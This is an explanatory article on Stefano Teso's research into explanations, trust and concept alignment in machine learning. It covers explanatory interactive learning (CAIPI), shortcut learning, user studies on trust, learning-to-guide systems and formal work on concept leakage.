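# Stefano Teso on explanations, trust and shared concepts between people and machines

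## Why does Stefano Teso tie trust in a model to its explanations?

Stefano Teso is a machine learning researcher at the University of Trento in Italy. He earned his doctorate there, was working at KU Leuven in Belgium when his first papers on explanations and trust came out, and now leads the Human-Aware Machine Intelligence group at Trento's Center for Mind/Brain Sciences (CIMeC). On his University of Trento page, *Stefano Teso*, he describes his subject as making machine learning models, particularly neural networks, trustworthy in high-stakes settings that involve people. He has done nearly all of the work with co-authors, at first Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt and later a changing group.

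A machine learning model learns from examples instead of following written rules. After training on enough labelled photographs, it can label new ones, often very accurately, but nobody can tell why it chose a label just by looking at its many internal numbers. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show why a model made a prediction. Teso's early work mostly uses input attributions, also called saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, that most influenced a prediction.

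Teso holds that explanations let people judge whether a model deserves trust, and that correcting those explanations lets people steer the model. Neither works well, in his view, unless the concepts involved have roughly the same meaning for the person and in the model. This last point became more important in his work over time. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) called agreement on what explanations mean "perhaps the most critical element" of this kind of interaction, and said it was hard to achieve.

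### The husky and the snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the best-known case for showing people a model's reasons. Ribeiro and his colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Snow had become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Such a model is right for the wrong reasons when it correctly labels a wolf because of the snow around it.

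The researchers then showed people ten predictions, including a husky in snow that the classifier took for a wolf and a wolf without snow that it took for a husky. Before seeing any explanations, more than a third of the participants trusted the classifier. A little less than half mentioned the snow, though all of them speculated about other patterns too. Trust dropped substantially after they saw the explanations. The experiment shows that an attribution can expose a shortcut, but it provides little evidence of how often this will happen, because the sample was small and the researchers had built the classifier to be bad.

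The explanations came from LIME, a method that treats the model *f* as a sealed box. LIME describes an input *x* by components that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of a picture. It makes many altered copies *x′* with some components switched off, runs *f* on each copy, and fits a simple linear model *g* to the results, with more weight on copies close to *x*. In the version that Teso and Kersting used, *g* minimises

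Σ k(x, x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))²

where k(x, x′) measures closeness and *g* may use only a handful of components. A large positive weight in *g* means that the component pushed the prediction towards the label that *f* gave, and a negative weight means that it pushed the other way.

So the person sees *g*, a local approximation of *f*. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes, and LIME's faithfulness depends partly on which random samples it draws. In their experiments for *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) ran LIME ten times per prediction and kept the components that came up most often. Faithfulness matters more when people act on the explanations. A bug that shows up in an unfaithful explanation may not exist in the model, and Teso and colleagues point out that asking somebody to correct such a bug is deceptive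 and wastes their effort. They also accept that some unfaithfulness is unavoidable, because a full account of a complex model would overwhelm the reader and faithful explanations can take a lot of computation.

### What trust between people has to do with it

Teso and Kersting first made the argument about trust in a 2018 preprint, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, which draws on psychology. Robert Hoffman and colleagues had argued in 2013 that trust between people depends on perceived competence, benevolence, understandability and directability, which is how quickly you can take control when something goes wrong. Teso and Kersting applied all of these except benevolence to classifiers, because it is often inappropriate to attribute good or ill will to a machine. Users can assess a model's competence by watching its behaviour and beliefs over time, understand it through its explanations,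 and direct it by teaching it how to act and what to believe.

Teso and Kersting focused on active learning, a way of training in which the model picks unlabelled examples for a person to label. This reduces the number of labels needed, but the person doesn't see what the model predicts or why, and she can't tell what her answers changed. Even if the program displayed its predictions, she would mostly see mistakes, because an active learner picks the cases on which it is uncertain and probably wrong. Teso and Kersting proposed explanatory interactive learning (XIL), in which the model explains its predictions during training and the user corrects both the predictions and the explanations.

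Their stated aim was "encouraging (or discouraging, if appropriate) trust", so the claim can be tested in both directions. Confidence should rise when the model has learned the right thing and fall when it hasn't. They also noted that early in training a model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw the user's attention to irrelevant details, so they suggested switching explanations on only after some initial rounds.

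### Seventeen students and nine pixels

To test the idea, Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory deep learning course. The task was to classify three-by-three-pixel black-and-white images. The researchers told the students the true rule, that an image is positive if its two top corners are white. The students watched three training sessions of five rounds each. In every session the machine showed the same images and made the same predictions, which were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. A knowledgeable annotator supplied the correct labels.

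The sessions differed only in their explanations. One had none. In another, the program highlighted the two most relevant pixels, which were the two top corners from the fourth round on. In the remaining session, the highlights never settled on the corners. After each session, the students answered three yes-or-no questions. The table gives the percentage who answered yes and the number of students each percentage implies.

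| Question | No explanations | Explanations reached the rule | Explanations did not reach the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system eventually learn to classify correctly? | 64.7% (11) | 76.5% (13) | 29.4% (5) |
| Did it eventually learn the correct rule? | 35.3% (6) | 64.7% (11) | 11.8% (2) |
| Would you like to check it on 10 random images? | 82.4% (14) | 70.6% (12) | 41.2% (7) |

The results match what the argument predicts. The predictions were identical throughout, so the students could have learned something new about the model only from the highlighted pixels, and they changed their minds in the appropriate direction. Teso and Kersting think the figure in the bottom right corner is low because students who had seen the model rely on the wrong pixels were confident in their distrust and felt less need to test it further.

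Still, the study had very few participants. Good explanations raised the number of students who believed in the rule from six to eleven. Each student answered for every session, so a paired test is appropriate, and it gives a p-value of about 0.06 even if five students switched to yes and nobody switched back. The difference between good and bad explanations, eleven students against two, is much stronger evidence, with a p-value below 0.03 however the individual answers fell. On the question about accuracy, bad explanations lost six believers compared with no explanations, while good ones gained only two. These results are too weak to support the 2018 preprint's claim that the study "validated our key assumption".

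Two features of the study's design matter more than its sample. The students knew the correct rule in advance and only had to compare the highlights with it, whereas a doctor or a loan officer often has no known rule to compare them with. The students also watched explanations without correcting any, so the study did not test directability, which is half of what sets XIL apart from ordinary XAI.

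### When explanations persuade

Teso later narrowed the claim. In their 2022 overview, Teso and colleagues write that user studies support the idea that explanations help people reject misbehaving models, but that the common claim that they help establish trust in deserving models "enjoys less empirical support". One possible reason is that participants often trust AI too much to begin with, which leaves little room for a good explanation to increase that trust. People who fail to understand an explanation may also immediately distrust a sound system, and in some cases merely seeing a machine's internal reasoning lowers trust. Malicious people can also manipulate explanations to make an unfair or faulty model look trustworthy. Teso and colleagues call such manipulation a serious concern for all of XAI, and they say the link between interaction and trust is under-explored.

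A large experiment had by then shown that explanations can lead people to misplace their trust in an AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the studies in which explained AI advice improved people's decisions had mostly used an AI far better than the people. In one of them, participants spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone managed 87.0%, so leaving the decision to the AI would have worked better. The researchers therefore chose three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. They studied 1,626 users across these tasks. Some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation,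 which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

AI help raised accuracy above what people or the AI achieved alone, but explanations added no measurable improvement. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence score and 88% when they also saw the words behind its predicted label. Explanations written by a human didn't significantly improve the review results either. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains when it was right and the losses when it was wrong cancelled out in the averages.

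Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the predicted label improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect this happened because most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy for humans to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less. This fits the student study. People use an explanation to catch errors when they can check it against something they already know, and otherwise tend to take it as an argument for the answer. If that reading is right, Teso and Kersting's result depends on users having the relevant knowledge, which their students were given.

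Correction, the part of XIL that the students never tried, has also had mixed results. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 people review 90 images in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. In half of the study's conditions, participants could fix wrong boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections. They rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less than participants who only marked each result as right or wrong. This happened whether the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the session, fell by the same amount or stayed level. The researchers think that fixing mistakes makes people remember them better. However, the participants were correcting the system's outputs, whereas XIL adds the correction of its explanations.

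A follow-up came closer. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, used a classifier that sorted textbook snippets into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most. They had sabotaged it slightly, so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as evidence for history. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and some also replaced the highlighted words with better ones. In neither of two experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 students, did the kind of feedback affect trust or perceived accuracy. (The paper's abstract repeats that feedback lowered trust in the face task, but in the new, extended version of that experiment the test on trust found no significant difference.)

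So correcting explanations neither raised nor lowered trust. Across all the groups, participants thought the classifier became more accurate from the first round to the last, though its accuracy stayed at 80% and it never received their feedback. This result is more awkward for Teso, because participants saw the faulty reasons throughout and still came away with a better opinion of the model. A working XIL system would have changed in response to the corrections, but this design could not test whether people would notice the difference.

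### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

Teso and Kersting argue that explanations help people understand a model and that trust depends on that understanding, so it matters whether people do understand a model better when its explanations are faithful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people recruited online in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Participants saw abstract curves overlaid with a heat map and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign each curve to Class A or Class B. The AI classified each curve by a single feature, a peak for A or a valley for B, hidden among random bumps of similar size. One group saw heat maps centred on that feature. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the true one by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants completed 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test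 rounds without it.

Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct explanations, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy at 70% and 55% was clearly worse than at full correctness and hardly differed between the two, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. There seems to be a threshold of correctness below which an explanation is close to useless and making it worse does little further damage.

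Even among the 51 people who got fully correct heat maps, only 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases, and many of the rest stayed near chance. Only 14 could name the peaks and valleys when asked what the AI was using. The heat maps showed them where to look but not what they were looking at, a gap that Teso tries to close in later work on shared concepts.

Baer and colleagues measured understanding rather than trust, but their questionnaire results also give reason for caution about trust. In the group with 55% correctness, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and none of them scored above 75%. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed. People's sense of understanding fell much more slowly than their ability to predict the model, so a poor explanation can leave someone feeling informed.

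### Guidance, and explanations held back

Teso and his co-authors have since worked on designs that address over-reliance more directly. In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) criticise learning to defer, a set-up in which the machine decides some cases and passes the risky ones to an expert. They argue that the expert may anchor on the machine's decisions and that she gets no help with the cases it passes to her. They propose learning to guide, in which the machine writes text meant to help the expert decide but never proposes a decision, and she alone is responsible for the outcome. Their implementation, SLOG, uses a small amount of human supervision to adapt a general-purpose language model to write such guidance. They describe the results on a medical diagnosis task as preliminary but promising. *Learning To Guide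 Human Decision Makers With Vision-Language Models* (2024) extended the idea to models that handle images as well as text.

Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) concede in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* that earlier versions of learning to guide produced text that was hard to take in because it covered every possible diagnosis. Their method, ConfGuide, first narrows the list of outcomes and then writes only about those. It chooses the list by conformal risk control, a statistical procedure that sets a cut-off to cap the false negative rate, here the share of true conditions that the list leaves out. They tested it on a medical task in which a patient can have several conditions at once and call the results promising. A doctor who reads about three conditions is less likely to think of a fourth, so shorter guidance brings back some of the anchoring that learning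 to guide was meant to remove. The cap matters because it limits how often the list omits a condition the patient has.

The other proposal is to withhold bad explanations. *Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback*, now titled *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), presents REX, a rejector that tries to identify the explanations users would judge to be bad. In tests with human quality ratings, REX let through a smaller share of low-quality explanations than every competing method at all 25 rejection rates. It also separated good from bad explanations at least 11% better than those methods on AUROC, a standard measure of how well a method ranks one group above another. The classic methods for rejecting uncertain predictions did about as well as random choice, so a model's uncertainty about its answer is a poor guide to whether people will find its explanation acceptable.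 Annotators found an average of 1.8 features with a wrong relevance score in the low-quality explanations and 0.7 in the high-quality ones.

User ratings measure whether an explanation looks right, not whether it is faithful to the model. A faithful map of the husky picture would highlight the snow, and most people would rate it badly. Withholding that case protects the user from a wrong answer, but a user who never sees the snow highlighted won't learn that the classifier depends on it and so has no reason to correct it.

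## Does correcting a model's explanation change how it decides?

XIL needs more than users who can recognise a bad explanation, because their corrections also have to alter the model. The first XIL method was CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting named after the caipirinha because it uses LIME. It runs in a loop:

1. CAIPI picks an unlabelled example, typically one on which the current model is uncertain.
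2. The model predicts a label.
3. LIME highlights the parts of the example that mattered most to the prediction.
4. The user checks the label and marks any parts of the explanation that should not count.
5. CAIPI turns those marks into extra training examples, called counterexamples.
6. The model trains again on the enlarged set, and the loop restarts until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

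If the prediction and the explanation are both correct, the model is right for the right reasons and the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the model is wrong for the wrong reasons. The user then corrects only the label, because CAIPI treats the explanation as wrong too and takes no feedback on it. The user corrects the explanation only when the model is right for the wrong reasons. Ordinary active learning misses this case because the predicted label is correct.

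### Six copies of a post

Suppose a classifier correctly labels an online post as being about atheism, but the words LIME highlights include "university" and "Tuesday". The user marks both as irrelevant. If CAIPI makes three counterexamples per marked word, it creates six copies of the post, three that change only "university" and three that change only "Tuesday". It labels all six "atheism" and adds them to the training set with the original. In general, *c* counterexamples for each of *m* marked components give *c* · *m* copies.

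The word now varies while the label stays the same, so the word becomes a worse guide to the label. A small example shows what this does to a linear classifier. Let *r* be a relevant feature and *s* an irrelevant one, and let the classifier score each example as

w_r · r + w_s · s

A max-margin classifier finds the smallest weights, measured by w_r² + w_s², that give every positive example a score of at least 1. With a single positive example where r = 1 and s = 1, it sets both weights to 0.5. If we add a positive counterexample with r = 1 and s = 0, its score is w_r, so w_r must be at least 1. The smallest solution is then w_r = 1 and w_s = 0, which gives the irrelevant feature s no weight.

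Teso and Kersting give a more general version. If two counterexamples differ only in *s* and both lie exactly on the margin, their scores are equal, so w_s · (s − s′) = 0 and w_s must be zero. Counterexamples away from the margin have no influence, so in practice CAIPI pushes w_s towards zero but doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had already proposed putting the correction into the training objective instead of the data. For one example, their loss is

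−log p_y + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

where p_k is the predicted probability of class *k*, *y* is the correct class and the θ_i are the network's weights. The first term rewards right answers and the last keeps the weights small. In the middle term, A_d is 1 if the user has marked input *d* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly a tiny change in that input would affect the predictions, so training favours networks that barely react to marked inputs. This works only for models with usable gradients, whereas CAIPI works with any classifier. On the other hand, the loss needs no extra copies, which Teso and colleagues say saves storage and shortens training for large models.

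### Tests with perfect corrections

Teso and Kersting compared the two methods on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing in ten classes. They added a patch of four by four pixels to a random corner of each image. The patch's shade indicated the label in the training images but was random in the test images. Without corrections, a small neural network was 97.8% accurate on the training images and 48.2% accurate on the test images. Test accuracy rose to 82.1% with one counterexample per image, 85.1% with three and 85.8% with five. The loss-based method reached 85.3%.

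These gains came from a change in how the network decided, because the patch carried no information in the test images. But Teso and Kersting added counterexamples for every training image, which no user could do by hand.

Their colours task was harder because the labels could not show which of two rules was right. Under one rule, an image of five by five pixels was positive if its four corners had the same colour. Under the other, it was positive if the three middle pixels of its top row all had different colours. Every image satisfied both rules or neither. Teso and Kersting gave corrections that favoured one rule and checked whether the classifier moved towards it. A classifier with an L1 penalty, which favours a few large weights, leaned towards the top-row rule by default and shifted clearly to the corner rule when corrected. Corrections had little effect on a classifier with an L2 penalty,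 which favours many small weights, because it could keep both rules at once. So corrections help only if training pushes the model to give up the rule the user rejects.

In all these experiments, a program simulated the user. Its corrections were always right and identified every irrelevant component that LIME had highlighted. Teso and Kersting acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, and suggest giving the counterexamples less weight in that case.

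### Diseased leaves and the jelly beneath them

Teso and co-authors then tried XIL on a scientific problem in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020, *Nature Machine Intelligence*). They trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves that researchers had infected with a fungus. The samples were discs cut from the leaves and laid on agar, a nutrient jelly. One network, trained on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph, reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class, where guessing scores 50%). Attribution maps showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar, which reflected light differently under infected leaves. It did so even when the leaf had visible spots.

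A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this judgement into a mask for every image and retrained the networks with a version of the right-for-the-right-reasons loss. The new attribution maps stayed on the leaf and often picked out the disease spots. This partly answers a worry about the student study, whose participants knew the correct rule in advance. The physiologist could rule out a wrong explanation even though she could not say what a valid one looks like in early disease.

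To see whether the decisions had changed too, the researchers replaced the background of the test images with a uniform value.

| Hyperspectral test images | Balanced accuracy before correction | Balanced accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average colour of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did better on both altered sets, so the correction changed its predictions as well as its heat maps. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because the benefit was 6 points with one replacement and 32 with the other. Part of the larger gap may come from the uncorrected network's trouble with an unfamiliar background colour. The method clearly failed on a network trained on ordinary colour images, which fell from 89% to 87% and did not fully ignore the background at any setting of the penalty.

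In the same project, Schramowski and colleagues repeated the student study with 106 people, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation. Participants saw 30 images while the simulated AI's accuracy climbed to 100%. Wrong explanations led to significantly lower overall trust than correct ones or none, but correct explanations did not lead to significantly higher trust than no explanations. This fits Teso's later, narrower claim that explanations mainly help people reject bad models. Like the students, these participants did not correct anything.

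### Approved explanations, unchanged decisions

The main objection to XIL is that a model can learn to produce explanations its user approves of and go on deciding as before. This can happen with the gradient penalty. Suppose a network's output jumps at the point where a patch goes from dark to light and is flat at other brightness levels. If every patch in the training images is clearly dark or clearly light, a tiny change to its brightness has no effect, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero even though the patch still determines the label.

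In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began by assuming that better attribution maps would go with better performance on new data. They tested several ways of making networks ignore everything outside a region marked by an expert, including the right-for-the-right-reasons loss. On artificial images with a planted shortcut, accuracy and attribution usually improved together. One exception was a network trained on images in which the researchers had scrambled everything outside the region. It never learned the shortcut and did well on the test, yet its attribution maps still highlighted the shortcut. On medical images, the methods helped when the test data differed from the training data, but networks with better maps did not reliably perform better.

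Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, examined the objection in more detail. They pasted images of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. They trained two kinds of network with four objectives, all of which used the outline of the clothing as the approved reason.

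| Objective | What it adds to training | Effect on decisions | Effect on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Copies that show only the clothing | Clearest improvement | Modest improvement |
| Uncertainty | Copies without the clothing, on which the network should be unsure | Rarely helpful | No consistent improvement |
| Invariance | A penalty for attribution outside the clothing | Small and inconsistent improvement | Clear improvement |
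| Alignment | A reward for attribution that matches the clothing's outline | Small and inconsistent improvement | Clear improvement |

To measure decisions, the researchers used test images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Adding altered copies raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, while the two objectives that act on attributions raised it by 1.6 points at most. The attribution objectives had the larger effect on explanations, moving up to 14 points more of the highlighting onto the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues also showed the networks images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. Sufficiency produced the most reliable shift towards the clothing, mainly for the corner square and for backgrounds that correlated strongly with the label. It was less effective against the tint, which also covered the clothing and so stayed in the copies.

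Better decisions did not always bring more faithful explanations. With the 95% background shortcut, Sufficiency made the main convolutional network more accurate and made it rely more on the clothing, but a standard measure of faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods tested. This is a problem for interactive systems, because users base their next correction on the explanation they see.

Dembinsky and colleagues did not test CAIPI. The most similar method in their study is sufficiency, which also changes the training data and keeps the label, so the results favour CAIPI's original design over the loss that replaced it in the plant study. The similarity is limited, because sufficiency removes everything outside the approved region, while CAIPI varies only what the user has marked, and she can mark only what LIME shows her. CAIPI would also be hard to use against a tint, since a tint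 is not a separate part of the image that can be varied.

The results are hard to reconcile with the Fashion-MNIST test, where the loss-based method did about as well as counterexamples. One possible reason is that the two penalties differ. Invariance penalises the share of attribution outside the clothing, and a network can reduce that share by becoming more sensitive to the clothing without becoming less sensitive to the shortcut. The loss of Ross and his co-authors directly penalises sensitivity to the marked inputs. The tasks also differed, and there may be no method that is best on every task. Teso and colleagues report that Friedrich and co-authors compared several XIL methods on a common set of tests and found none that won on all of them.

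### Will the user see the error?

Users can correct only the errors that come up. In CAIPI the machine selects the examples, and it tends to select those it is uncertain about. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, pointed out that a classifier can also be confidently wrong about whole regions of its data. It will rarely select examples from those regions, so the user sees predictions and explanations only from regions where it is uncertain, and may overestimate the classifier. They call this narrative bias. In a simulation with 25 small clusters of a rare class, after 140 queries an active learner was still selecting examples from the clusters it had already found.

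Their remedy replaces local explanations, which cover one prediction each, with a global explanation that summarises the whole classifier as a short set of rules. For a hepatitis data set, one rule predicted death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose alkaline phosphatase was above 73. A doctor can look for a rule that seems wrong and supply the case of a patient who contradicts it. She must also choose the examples herself, because a machine that chose them would keep missing its blind spots, whatever explanations it displayed.

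On the simulated clusters, this approach reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that here gives both classes equal weight) of 0.70, compared with 0.52 and 0.55 for two kinds of active learning. On real data sets the differences were mostly small, and on a few it did worse. The simulated supervisor knew all the correct labels and usually picked out the worst rule immediately. The approach still worked fairly well when the supervisor was less attentive, but the study did not test whether a person can find the bad rule. Popordanoska and colleagues accept that reading a set of rules takes more effort than reading one explanation, and suggest switching to global explanations only occasionally.

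People may also see a shortcut and not object to it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged from images whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. It explained each decision by showing five other images that it supposedly treated as similar. Five images with the same background as the original suggested that the AI was using the background, which had no bearing on the danger. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on new images.

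Participants gave the AI an average of 55.0 points out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which is not a significant difference. Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones and 40 showed little preference. When the person's distance from the tracks varied across the five images but the action stayed the same, participants rated the AI higher if the background also stayed the same. Müller and Klausing suspect that people ignored the background because they were judging whether the features mattered for danger, rather than whether the AI relied on the background.

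The participants were not railway experts, and nobody asked them to mark irrelevant features, as users do in XIL. Asking them directly might have helped. But XIL depends on users treating a repeated background as a fault, and most participants didn't, even after a warning.

### Noise and effort

Teso and his co-authors acknowledge several of these problems. Schramowski and colleagues state that XIL assumes explanations and feedback are faithful, and that even scientific experts do not always know the right reasons for a prediction. They call for more faithful explanation methods and for trying XIL on models people can interpret directly. Teso and colleagues add that a set of local explanations can mislead even if each one is faithful, because together they may leave out much of what the model does.

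Noise is a bigger problem in corrections to explanations than in labels, because a correction carries more information and a mistaken one can do more harm. Teso and colleagues propose guiding the people who give corrections, letting them revisit suspicious examples, and developing training methods that tolerate errors. Teso had already designed a loss function for corrections that are partial or not quite right.

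They argue that the effort is limited because users need to correct only the faults a model actually shows, whereas methods that train on a fixed data set need somebody to mark the relevant parts of every example beforehand. They also argue that a few explanations can often replace many labels. But marking individual pixels is slow, so they recommend asking for it only when labels are not enough. In 2022 they knew of no research on how to decide when that is. The plant study avoided most of this work because one judgement about the background applied to every image, which would not have been possible if the shortcut had been somewhere on the leaf.

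## Why should a model's concepts match those of its user?

Marking a region as irrelevant works when nothing in it should count, as with the agar behind the beet leaves. It works less well when an object has several properties and only some of them are valid reasons. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive" and an attribution map highlights the car. The same pixels show that the object is a car, that it is red and that it is sporty, so the user can't tell from the map which property the model responded to, or how it would label a red bicycle or a grey sports car. Marking the pixels as irrelevant would reject all three properties at once. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) use this example in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* to explain why XAI research has moved towards concepts, which are higher-level properties such as "red" or "car".

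### Predicting through concepts

A concept-based model first predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The first step is usually an ordinary neural network. The second is simple enough for a person to follow, most often a weighted sum:

s_y = Σ_j w_yj · z_j

Here z_j measures how strongly concept *j* is present in the input, w_yj is the weight of that concept for label *y*, and the model picks the label with the highest score s_y. If "red" has a strength of 0.9 and a weight of 2, while "car" has a strength of 1 and a weight of 0.1, they add 1.8 and 0.1 to the score, so the user can see that the colour mattered more. The label depends on the input only through the concepts, so this explanation is guaranteed to be faithful to the second step. LIME doesn't offer that guarantee, and neither do concept-based explainers such as TCAV, which look for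 concepts inside a black-box network that is already trained.

All this helps only if the quantity named "red" represents the colour red. A model trained only on final labels can predict them correctly using concepts that don't match their names. This is called a reasoning shortcut. The obvious remedy is to label the concepts too, as researchers do for concept bottleneck models, which trains the model to predict "red" for images that people have marked as red.

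That isn't enough either. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) repeated an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. They trained a concept bottleneck model on images of handwritten 4s and 5s, with one fully labelled concept for each digit. Then they gave it all the other digits and used the two concepts to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Neither concept should help with that, but the predictions were about 64% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

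Concept leakage occurs when a learned concept carries information that its name does not cover. If the concept "red" also responds to a few blue objects, a model may label a blue object positive and give "red" as the reason. Checking concepts against their labels can miss the problem, because a concept can match every label and still carry extra information.

Labels also reflect the people who wrote them. A doctor may need an explanation to use the concept "intraepithelial", which would be gibberish to her patient. Even a familiar word in a public data set may mean something different to the annotators than to the person who later reads the explanation.

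### The name transfer game

Marconato and his co-authors therefore include the user in their mathematical framework. In it, factors in the world produce an input, such as a picture. The model maps the picture to its own internal concepts, and a person who looks at the same picture maps it to hers. The two sets of concepts form separately, and neither has to match the factors behind the picture. A colour-blind person may not distinguish wavelengths that helped to produce the image, and most people can see that an apple is red without knowing the biology that ripened it.

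A user attaches names to her own concepts. The researchers argue that communication works if she can transfer those names to the model's concepts without changing what they mean. They call this match concept alignment and explain it through a game. The user has a set of knobs that each change one property of a picture, and a display of the model's concepts. She turns the "size" knob and watches the display. If she can work out which of the model's concepts corresponds to size, she gives it that name.

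In the simplest version, the person understands some of the factors behind the picture directly, so these factors can stand for her concepts. The model is aligned if each machine concept that she is supposed to understand has the form

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

where M_j is the machine concept, G_π(j) is the human concept that it corresponds to, N_j is independent random noise, and μ_j is the function that turns the human value into the machine value. The map π records which machine concept goes with which human concept. Several machine concepts may share a human one, as with temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, but every human concept in the set needs at least one. There are two conditions:

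- **No mixing:** as long as G_π(j) stays the same, M_j does not change, whatever happens to the other factors.
- **Monotonicity:** as G_π(j) increases, the average of M_j over the noise always rises or always falls.

Take pictures that differ only in shape (circle = 0, square = 1) and size (small = 1, medium = 2, large = 3), and ignore the noise. Here are three ways a model could represent them:

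| Representation | M₁ | M₂ | What the user sees | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 10 × size | 1 − shape | Each knob moves one concept in one direction | Yes |
| Mixed | size + shape | size − shape | Each knob moves both concepts | No |
| Scrambled | 2, 3, 1 for small, medium, large | shape | The size knob moves only M₁, which rises and then falls | No |

The mixed representation loses no information, since a program could recover size as (M₁ + M₂)/2. But a medium circle and a small square both give M₁ = 2, so neither "size" nor "shape" is the right name for M₁. The scrambled representation is disentangled, meaning each machine concept carries information about at most one factor. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement, which researchers often treat as a sign of interpretability, is equivalent to the no-mixing condition, so it does not guarantee monotonicity. In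 the scrambled case, a user who took M₁ for size would think the largest objects were the smallest.

A model's concepts rarely match a person's one to one. A model might store an object's position as an angle and a distance, each of which combines the left-right and up-down positions a person thinks in. A looser version of the definition allows this mixing within a block of related concepts, provided the person can follow the transformation, but there is no agreed way to decide whether she can. Human concepts can also affect one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, and a person who knows this expects the model's "colour" to change when its "temperature" does. If the model represents the two as unrelated, she will draw wrong conclusions from it even though each concept matches hers on its own.

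### Why aligned concepts do not leak

Suppose a model learns concepts for the shape and size of a sprite, a small white figure on a black background, and somebody uses those two concepts to predict which corner the sprite is closer to. The answer depends only on position. If the concepts are aligned, one depends only on shape and the other only on size, apart from independent noise. When the experimenter sets position independently of shape and size, the concepts contain no information about position, and no predictor that uses only them can beat guessing.

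Marconato and colleagues define the amount of leakage, Λ, as how much better the best predictor does with the concepts than without them, measured in average log-likelihood. They show that

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(P; Y)

where I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), M stands for the learned concepts, Y for the label and P for the excluded factors, here position. With aligned concepts, Λ is zero.

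*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) also argues in the other direction, that zero leakage means the concepts contain no information about the excluded factors. This step appears to be wrong, and it remains in the published version. It relies on the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Since the label Y depends on the concepts M only through position P, the inequality gives I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; P), but the article reverses the sign. For example, let the label depend only on whether the sprite is on the left or the right, and let the "size" concept also pick up the sprite's vertical position. That concept can't predict the label, so the leakage Λ is zero, yet it contains information about position. The proof that alignment prevents leakage does not use this step. The error matters for testing, because finding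 no leakage with one label doesn't show that a concept contains no information about the excluded factors.

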